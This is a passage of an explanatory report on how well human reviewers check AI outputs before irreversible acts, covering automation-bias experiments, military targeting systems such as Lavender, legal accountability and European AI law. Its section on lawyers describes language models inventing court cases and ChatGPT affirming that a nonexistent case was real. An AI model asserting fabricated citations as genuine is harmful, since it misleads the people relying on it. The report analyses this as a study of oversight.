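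Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the civilians', and suggest that military education and experience with AI may help explain this. However, the cadets also got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, so some of the difference may be that the cadets could see the answer for themselves. Either way, the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they are good at the task.

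Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared unmarked, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they decided again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

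In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identifications in 58% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72% before they heard from the robot and 54% after it disagreed. In the second, the 423 online participants reversed theirs in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. They changed their minds about firing roughly as often.

These participants formed their own view first and were free to keep it, but they had no way to check it. The marked image was gone, nobody told them how well they were doing, and their average confidence at the start was only about 55%. Reversing their view most of the time would make sense if the robot were more accurate than they were. Participants in the second experiment rated it as more capable than themselves, but they had no good evidence for this. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does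 not resemble real targeting, and they did not recruit soldiers, so the experiments can't show how often a trained officer would defer to the robot. They do show that a person's final decision may add no protection if the person has only a vague memory and the machine's output to rely on.

People don't defer to machines about everything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the advice blindly. But these were their own accounts, and they may not have noticed or admitted that the advice had swayed them. They may also expect a machine to be better at recognising what is in an image than at moral judgement.

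### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't tell whether an output is right should say so, so that someone can look again or postpone the decision. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

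In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. The AI sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved from the first one. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. They were told this rule only at the start of the third experiment, but were reminded of it with every question in the fourth and fifth. Participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer in the third and fourth experiments, but it appeared automatically in the fifth.

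| Experiment | Result | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (812 people) | Declined | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| | Correct | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843 people) | Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| | Correct | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853 people) | Declined | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| | Correct | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this weakening in any of the three experiments. In the third experiment, money had no clear effect on declining. In the fourth, where participants saw constant reminders, it increased declining both with and without AI. In the fifth, the increase was clear only with AI.

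Money helped more with accuracy. In all three experiments, participants with access to AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake. They also asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. So people could recover some of their own judgement when they had a reason to, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

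With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% sure. If the rates in the table are shares of all six questions, participants in the fourth experiment who played for money without AI lost about half a cent per question on average. Those with AI lost about six cents, because they answered roughly three quarters of the questions wrong. Yet in the third experiment, among participants who did not play for money, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

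Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't delegating sensibly, because the AI was unreliable. But participants didn't know this. Several newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone familiar with them had some reason to expect good advice. Given what they could have known, some participants may have relied on the AI reasonably. The researchers haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

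A mistaken attack is a far greater loss than ten cents, and people might be more careful when more is at stake. But the participants stood to lose their own money, while a reviewer who approves an attack usually risks someone else's life.

### Whether people do better with AI than either does alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by a small margin (0.23 standard deviations). The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

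In October 2026, the same researchers released a larger analysis that covered only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

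AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures for the newer analysis. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it may contain undetected mistakes. The results also varied widely between experiments. Still, the overall pattern matches that of the 2024 analysis. Beating the better of the human and the AI is also a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which is better.

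A human check is most promising when the reviewers are better than the AI at the task. Army analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven in the tests reported in 2024, so letting the analysts overrule Maven should have helped. If the AI is more accurate, reviewers who overrule it freely may introduce more errors than they correct.

Whether a reviewer can do such harm also depends on what they can change. A reviewer with only a veto, who can stop attacks but not order them, cannot turn a correct decision to hold fire into a wrongful attack. If their judgement is poor, they will instead cause delays and missed targets. Average accuracy in an experiment can therefore understate how much a veto protects the people who might be hit. This protection would shrink if the staff who nominate targets became less careful because they expected someone else to catch their mistakes.

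### The reports about Lavender

The best-known allegations of an inadequate human check concern Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers for an article about it in *+972 Magazine* and on the Hebrew news site *Local Call*.

According to these officers, the military approved widespread use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, according to the report. If 10% of them were marked wrongly, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list, though being on it did not mean that the military attacked them.

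The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the outcome to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept, citing a later article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. This would make the commanders' rules more responsible than hurried reviewers. Both explanations could be partly right, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate has little reason to require long checks.

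Outsiders can't settle the dispute with the evidence available. The officers were anonymous, and the military has an interest in denying their account. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that without privileged access, it is hard to establish exactly what role an AI system played in a particular attack. Records of how long reviewers spent on each file and how many names they rejected would resolve much of the dispute, but none are public.

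If the officers' account is accurate, more time alone would not have fixed the check. The errors they described included marking relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Many of these people would have been men, so confirming the target's sex could not have exposed those mistakes. A 90% chance of being right was also below the threshold in the arms depot example for an irreversible attack when the commander had time to learn more.

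### Ways to strengthen a check

Reviewers could assess the evidence before seeing the AI's output. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears. In an earlier experiment, a similar forced wait made people accept fewer AI outputs, both correct and incorrect. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study judged first and still reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed. An initial judgement is not a safeguard if the reviewer can drop it without new evidence.

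A stricter rule would prohibit an attack when the reviewer's initial judgement differs from the AI's output, until someone obtains more information. Suppose reviewers identify sites correctly 72% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both must identify a site as enemy before an attack, 2.8% of civilian sites would be wrongly approved, compared with 10% for the AI alone. The rule would also delay about 35% of attacks on real enemy sites, so it suits targets that will stay in place while someone gets more information.

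Holbrook and colleagues also suggest letting people request the AI's advice instead of showing it automatically. The film experiments give this idea little support. When money was at stake, people declined 8% of questions if they could choose whether to see the AI's answer and 7% if it always appeared. Most people who had the choice asked to see the answer most of the time.

Giving reviewers separate evidence has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs encourage people to question outputs and verify them independently. Evidence that looks separate must also come from a separate source. If a map label and an analyst's note both come from the same old database, they will agree even when the database is wrong.

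An organisation can also require reviewers to record their reasons for approving an output. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people held accountable for accuracy relied less on automation and accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations. That supports making people answer for their decisions, but the experiment didn't directly test written reasons. A reviewer could just write "flagged by the system", so a more useful form would ask for evidence that would justify the attack to someone who had never seen the output.

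Lehle and Kaesmayr propose building such steps into the process, so that work cannot continue until a person has made certain decisions. They argue that neither training nor a better interface can fix a safeguard that depends on people staying alert. The cadets' results are some evidence that training helps, but the cadets were also more skilled at the task, which may explain the results. Lehle and Kaesmayr designed their process for analysing texts and have not tested whether it improves people's work.

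The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about competing tasks suggests that reviewers with fewer other duties would check more carefully. A limit is simple to calculate. If a proper check takes half an hour, ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts can handle 240 outputs a day. The other 760 have to wait or go to uses where a mistake does less harm.

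In theory, a second reviewer could help a great deal. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, an error rate of 5% falls to 1%, and a second who independently catches 80% of the rest reduces it to 0.2%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and then catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the final rate is 0.7%. If both miss the same errors, it stays at 1%. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's answer, and preferably with different evidence.

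### When the conditions hold

Villar calls the legitimacy that human approval gives to these systems an illusion. That criticism is fair when the person approving cannot assess the target, but human checks can still prevent errors. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors prevents 40 wrong decisions a day. The 2024 meta-analysis also found that people and AI did better together when the people were more accurate than the AI.

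Petrov's decision in 1983 shows what a useful check can look like. He had his own reasons to doubt the warning, a few minutes to think, and the authority to report a false alarm. An officer who had only an attack warning on a screen and a button marked "confirm" would have been much less likely to judge correctly.

Organisations can look for signs that their checks are failing. If testing shows that 5% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers reject only 0.5% of all outputs, the reviewers are catching at most a tenth of the errors. A higher rejection rate is harder to interpret, because some of the rejected outputs may have been right.

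A better test is to plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewers find. Airport security services do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. An armed force could do the same with target files, as long as it removed every planted file before anyone could act on it. Planted errors would also give reviewers of a very reliable system regular practice at finding mistakes. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes, though, because a reviewer who notices a hospital labelled as a tank factory may still miss that a depot closed last year.

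## What legal accountability adds to trust, and what it cannot

People sometimes take more care to avoid a mistake when they will have to answer for it, which is why people often say they can trust a decision made with AI if someone is accountable for it. The effect depends on how much control the accountable person has and how likely anyone is to discover the mistake. The penalties also vary by job. A radiologist who misses a tumour can face a lawsuit and a disciplinary tribunal, while an analyst who approves a mistaken strike may face neither, and the public may never learn the analyst's name.

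### What accountability means

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from criminal penalties to a damaged reputation. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a tribunal that hears a surgeon's explanation and accepts it has still held the surgeon to account.

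An air force that publishes its casualty figures is being transparent, but by this definition it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the figures and the answers can have consequences.

People also use "responsible" to mean causing a harm, deserving blame for it or being liable to pay for it, and none of these always coincides with accountability. Suppose scan software labels a harmless mass as malignant and a surgeon removes the kidney. The label helped cause the loss, but nobody can sensibly blame software. The surgeon helped cause it too, but deserves moral blame only for doing something wrong, such as skipping a biopsy. Under a rule of strict liability, the hospital would have to pay the patient even if everyone there had been careful. The surgeon may also be held accountable, by having to explain the operation to a tribunal, even if the tribunal finds no fault.

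### Why people who must answer may take more care

Bovens notes that people often expect criticism from the body they answer to and change their conduct beforehand. An official who will have to justify stopping a family's benefits has a reason to read the file first and record what it shows. The official also has a reason to refuse to act when the software gives only a score, because a high score alone is a poor justification to give a tribunal. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, accountable people accepted fewer wrong recommendations, which suggests that this motive can affect behaviour.

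Economists have studied a similar incentive in accident law. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, considers someone who spends x on care, after which an accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises the total

x + p(x)h

If the injurer has to pay h after every accident, this total is also the injurer's own expected cost, so the injurer will choose the same level of care.

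In the earlier comparison of policies, when each error caused a loss of 10,000, an unchecked output cost 200 on average and a checked one cost 90, including 50 for the check. But if the loss falls entirely on claimants, a benefits office saves 50 by skipping the check. If the office must compensate them in full, skipping the check costs it an average of 200 instead of 90, so it has a reason to check.

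Most accident law uses a negligence rule, under which injurers pay only if they took too little care. The office would still check, because checking costs it 50 and skipping the check costs it 200. But it no longer pays for the errors that get past a proper check, so it may use the system too much. If each decision is worth 70 to the office, it gains 20 every time, even though the average cost to everyone combined is 90. Shavell finds that this problem is general, because negligence rules affect how carefully people act but not how often. An armed force that vets every target properly but attacks ten times as many could do far more harm without being negligent in any one case.

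A court can also enforce only the kinds of care it can observe. It usually can't tell, to use Shavell's example, how often a driver looked in the rear-view mirror. A log may show that an analyst had a target file open for eleven minutes and then approved it, but not whether the analyst read it. If the analyst had to record the evidence for the attack, an investigator could compare that record with the file.

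Legal accountability gives outsiders some reason for trust. A patient who can't assess the scan software may know that the surgeon would have to justify an unnecessary operation, and can infer that the surgeon probably looked at more than the software's label. But that is evidence of the surgeon's effort, and the software may be just as inaccurate as it would be without legal accountability.

### When the incentive fails

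The office has less financial reason to check if victims rarely discover who harmed them. If only one in ten errors leads to a payment, skipping the check costs the office 20 on average, while checking costs it 54. In this example, the office saves money by skipping the check whenever victims trace fewer than about 31% of its errors.

Shavell proposes raising the damages in proportion, so that the office would pay 100,000 for each error that someone traces. This works only if the injurer has the money. Someone who can lose at most 3,000 has no financial reason to spend 50 on the check, however large the harm to others. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It applies to almost any individual whose decisions can kill, because no analyst could pay the damages for the deaths of a family. Tracing errors is especially hard in war, where the evidence may be secret and survivors may not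 know that software was involved.

Accountability can make people rely on AI more if following an output is easier to defend than overruling it. In a randomised study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The jurors may have been reasonable, since ignoring a correct warning is some evidence of carelessness. But a radiologist who expects to face such jurors has a reason to follow up every flag, even those that look false, and the extra tests can harm patients.

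Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor received advice from an AI and then chose a treatment that harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. The study used invented cases, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses on what a competent doctor would have done. Still, it suggests that doctors can't count on independent judgement to protect them from liability.

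A commander could face the same pressure. If a commander cancels a strike that the software recommended and the enemy then fires missiles from the site, the records will show whose decision it was. A commander who approves a mistaken strike can say that the software recommended it and the staff agreed.

### The moral crumple zone

An accountable person who can't prevent a mistake may still get the blame for it. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator nearest a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by collapsing in a crash.

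One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected. A junior pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the aircraft's angle was so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correct action seem like a mistake.

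Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated Airbus aircraft instead of flying by hand. American news reports nevertheless focused on the crew's confusion. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made a fatal error, but she objects to explanations that mention only that error. She makes a similar point about the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps partly because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and another gauge misled them.

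In 2018 a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not operate while that software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame because her job was to watch the road, but she had no say in how Uber had set up the braking.

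Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months looking for the cause, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish thinks operators are more likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident. That is a bad sign for military reviewers, because news of a mistaken strike can spread within hours and the reviewer will have had the file open.

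Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea about public perceptions of blame, so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is or how courts will assign liability. But they suggest how accountability can make a system less safe. Suppose an armed force gives its analysts twelve minutes per target and disciplines an analyst after each mistaken strike. The analysts can't create more time, so the threat of discipline does little to improve their checks. Their superiors could reduce the number of targets or have the model fixed, but they have less reason to do so because the analysts take the blame.

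### Paying afterwards or setting rules beforehand

Money can't restore a lost life, a wrongly removed kidney, or two years spent in prison because of a false match. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. Families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

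Shavell (2008) argues in *Liability for Accidents*, an encyclopedia entry, that the main justification for liability is that it gives people a reason to prevent accidents. If the only aim were to compensate victims, he argues, insurance would do it far more cheaply, because legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. The threat of liability can therefore prevent deaths that no payment could undo. But it will prevent fewer if courts set damages well below the harm, for example by counting only lost earnings when a retired person dies.

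*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety rules set in advance. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each method costs to run. The table applies these factors to two mistakes.

| | A lender wrongly refuses a loan | An armed force strikes the wrong house |
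|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The lender knows its applicants | The armed force knows the target and the intelligence |
| Whether the injurer can pay | Usually | The state can pay money, but an individual officer could pay very little |
| Whether victims are likely to sue | Some will, if they learn the reason | Rarely, because they may be dead, abroad or without access to a court |
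| Running costs | Liability costs little unless someone complains | Checking every target takes staff time, but a mistake can kill a family |

The people making a decision usually know more about it than a distant regulator, which favours liability in both cases. For the strike, however, the difficulty of suing is a strong reason to set rules beforehand. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about the risks and some injurers would never have to pay in full. An armed force could follow this by requiring a check before every attack and an inquiry after every suspected mistake, partly to find out whether the check was adequate.

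### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that AI can cause harms for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias (2004) introduced the argument in *The Responsibility Gap*, and Robert Sparrow (2007) applied it to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. Together, they give roughly the following argument:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could control or foresee it.
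2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can control or foresee.
3. So it would be unfair to hold the maker or the user responsible for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either. Sparrow argues that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer.
5. So for some of this harm, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

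Sparrow argues that fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

The first reply is that commanders and developers remain responsible for choosing to use the machine. A commander who knows that a model is wrong about one building in ten can foresee that it will get some buildings wrong, even without knowing which ones. An officer who fires inaccurate rockets into a city doesn't know which houses they will hit, and few people would excuse the officer for that reason. So the first premise is plausible only if it means foreseeing the general kind of error, and in that case the argument doesn't excuse anyone who knowingly uses an unreliable or untested system.

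This reply leaves a smaller gap. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly, a commander uses it as intended, and it fails in a way no competent person would have predicted. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, as may be true when a well-maintained aircraft engine fails. Sparrow could answer that deaths in war are different because someone is choosing whom to kill. It does seem wrong to tell a bereaved family that nobody is responsible. But a duty to explain doesn't require guilt, so an armed force can still name an officer who must investigate and explain what happened.

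The argument also applies less directly to decision support. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, while a decision support system's false identification causes harm only if people act on it. Someone therefore had a chance to stop the attack. But the paper also warns that this person can end up passively approving whatever the system recommends, in which case holding only that person responsible would create another moral crumple zone.

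Another reply is that many people can share responsibility. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) argues that control over these systems is spread over their whole life, from the decision to invest in one to the evaluation after its use. On this view, looking for one person who controlled the outcome is a mistake. But sharing liability can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a developer, an image supplier, a hospital and a radiologist would each pay a quarter of a 10,000 loss. Any of them could run the check for 50 and prevent 160 of expected harm, but whoever ran it would save only 40, so none of them has a financial reason to do it.

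Shavell shows that a negligence rule can avoid this problem, because a party that alone neglects its duty pays for the whole loss. If the check is clearly the hospital's job, skipping it costs the hospital 200 on average instead of 50. Responsibility is therefore easier to share if each party knows its specific task. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the design of military AI, the way suppliers license it and the role of private companies all make accountability harder.

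Critics of the argument also say that large organisations had responsibility gaps long before AI. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Many people work on a policy, and staff often leave before anyone sees the results, so an organisation's conduct can come from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Military investigators found mistakes by the aircrew and by commanders on the ground, and concluded that none had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people faced disciplinary measures, but nobody faced criminal charges.

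That example shows that accountability gaps can arise without AI, but it doesn't make new ones acceptable. Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with the problem of many hands: hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last the fairest, but it requires evidence of what each person did. An AI system could help provide that evidence if it recorded every output and approval. It could also make the evidence harder to get if nobody can reconstruct why the model marked a building or which version was running that day.

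### Who answers for a mistaken strike

International law places much of the legal responsibility on states. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. A state can't avoid this responsibility by saying that an analyst misread a screen or that a company wrote the software. Finding a court to hear a claim is difficult, however. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012, it held that one country's courts generally can't hear claims against another state over its armed forces' conduct in war, even for grave violations.

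Individuals can be prosecuted for war crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person must mean to engage in the conduct and must be aware of the relevant facts, or that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have generally read this as excluding recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A factual mistake is a defence if it means the person lacked that intent or knowledge.

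Suppose a commander approves an attack on a building that a model has marked as an arms depot. The military has tested the model in that region, an analyst has independently examined recent images, and nothing suggests that anyone lives there. The building turns out to be a family's home. The commander is very unlikely to have committed a war crime, having honestly believed the building was a depot. Relying on the model was also appropriate if a longer look would probably have revealed nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the ban on attacking civilians when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake. Either way, the commander can still owe an explanation to an inquiry, and the state can still pay the family.

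Now suppose the analyst had reported children's bicycles outside and the newest image was two years old, but the commander approved the attack without asking for another look. This reliance was clearly inappropriate. The state probably broke its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. The commander might still escape conviction at the International Criminal Court, because ignoring signs of civilians isn't the same as knowing they are there. Judges could infer knowledge if the signs were overwhelming. Other courts have applied a lower standard. In *Galić* (2003), the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Many national military codes also punish negligence in carrying out a duty, usually with lesser penalties.

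Command responsibility may not fill the gap. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty if they knew or should have known that forces under their control were committing crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But this applies only if the subordinates committed a crime. An analyst who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed one, and a model can't. So a commander who should have known that the software was misidentifying homes may not be guilty.

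Either commander might say there was no time to check further. That could be a good justification during an enemy attack, but Human Rights Watch argues that it fails when an armed force created the time pressure by choosing an AI-enabled method of attack. If so, the officers who set the pace of the campaign should have to answer as well as the one who approved the target.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

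Accountability should be very effective for lawyers. Language models sometimes invent court cases, but a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. The lawyer who signs a filing has a duty to the court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to find mistakes, and the judge can impose a penalty almost immediately.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and cited cases that didn't exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for continuing to defend them after the court questioned whether they existed. The court could penalize them without proof of a war crime, which would have been needed to punish the commander who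 ignored the bicycles.

Courts have since become stricter. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings. The next month, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from the case for invented citations, including lawyers who had not used the AI themselves. She wrote that fines and public embarrassment were not effective deterrents.

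By the end of 2025, researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide involving material invented by AI. These cases show that people continue to make an easily avoidable mistake even when they have signed their names, are likely to be caught and will be punished. The count can't show how many mistakes the penalties prevented, because some cases involved people without lawyers and the use of AI had grown quickly. Most of the listed mistakes were reversible, because a judge could disregard the false citation before deciding the case.

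### Whether trust requires a named person

Naming an accountable person isn't enough to make trust appropriate. The overconfident Air Force program would have been no more accurate if a general had signed every output. The person named may also lack the time or authority to reject an output, or may know that nobody is likely to trace a mistake.

Trust does not always require legal accountability. A doctor can reasonably rely on a blood test with a long and representative record of correct results without knowing who would be legally responsible for an error.

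Naming a person who is answerable for the decision matters more when the evidence is weaker and the act is irreversible, as in most military targeting. A commander depends on other people to have checked the particular building and reported their doubts. In these cases an armed force should name that person before it attacks on the basis of an AI output. The person needs access to the evidence and the power to refuse, and must answer to a body that will investigate mistakes. The people who chose the system and set the pace of work should also answer to that body.

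## What the law requires before an irreversible act

People who act on AI outputs, such as surgeons and military commanders, need to know in advance what standard a tribunal would judge them by. Europe has fairly detailed laws on AI in civilian decisions such as hiring and lending, but these laws do not cover armed forces. The duties of armed forces before an attack come mainly from rules that states agreed long before software could mark a building as a target.

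### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for what it calls high-risk systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, and many systems for policing and border control. Software that marks tumours on scans usually counts too, because an outside body has to certify it as a medical device.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system's outputs inform a human decision. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,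 training and authority.

These duties cover several of the conditions for a useful human check. But Article 14 sets no minimum for the time spent on each case or the share of errors reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias may also do little by itself to reduce it. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, the robot told participants that it could be wrong, and they still reversed most of their judgements when it disagreed.

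Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The user can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who knows that the first approved a match may catch far fewer errors. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the uses where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or deportation. Even with a waiver, police can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match.

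Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital with tumour-marking software still has to follow medical device law and negligence law.

Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble says international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The exclusion depends on how people use a system, so if a police force borrowed an army's image classifier to look for suspects, the Act would apply to the police.

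### When a score counts as a decision

An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right under Article 22 not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right doesn't apply if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

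European data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change it. On that reading, a bank can't avoid the article by having an employee just sign every refusal its software recommends.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and provides the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the details as a trade secret and argued that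 only lenders made decisions. The court reasoned that accepting this argument could leave borrowers without an explanation, because the lender usually can't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

The court considered how much the score influenced the outcome, regardless of who signed the refusal. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. But the judgment gives no percentage, and frequent agreement is weak evidence of influence by itself. If loan officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be following the score, or they may have read the accounts and reached the same conclusion. A judge could ask what else the officers looked at and whether they ever lent to applicants with low scores.

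By the same reasoning, an officer who approved almost every name on a machine-generated list after 20 seconds would hardly be making the decision. This is only an analogy, because the GDPR doesn't govern attacks in war.

### Whether civil law asks if a decision is reversible

Neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR distinguishes between reversible and irreversible decisions. Article 22 covers any decision with a significant enough effect. Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, but leaves the details to developers and users. That requirement could justify a stricter check before an amputation than before a loan refusal.

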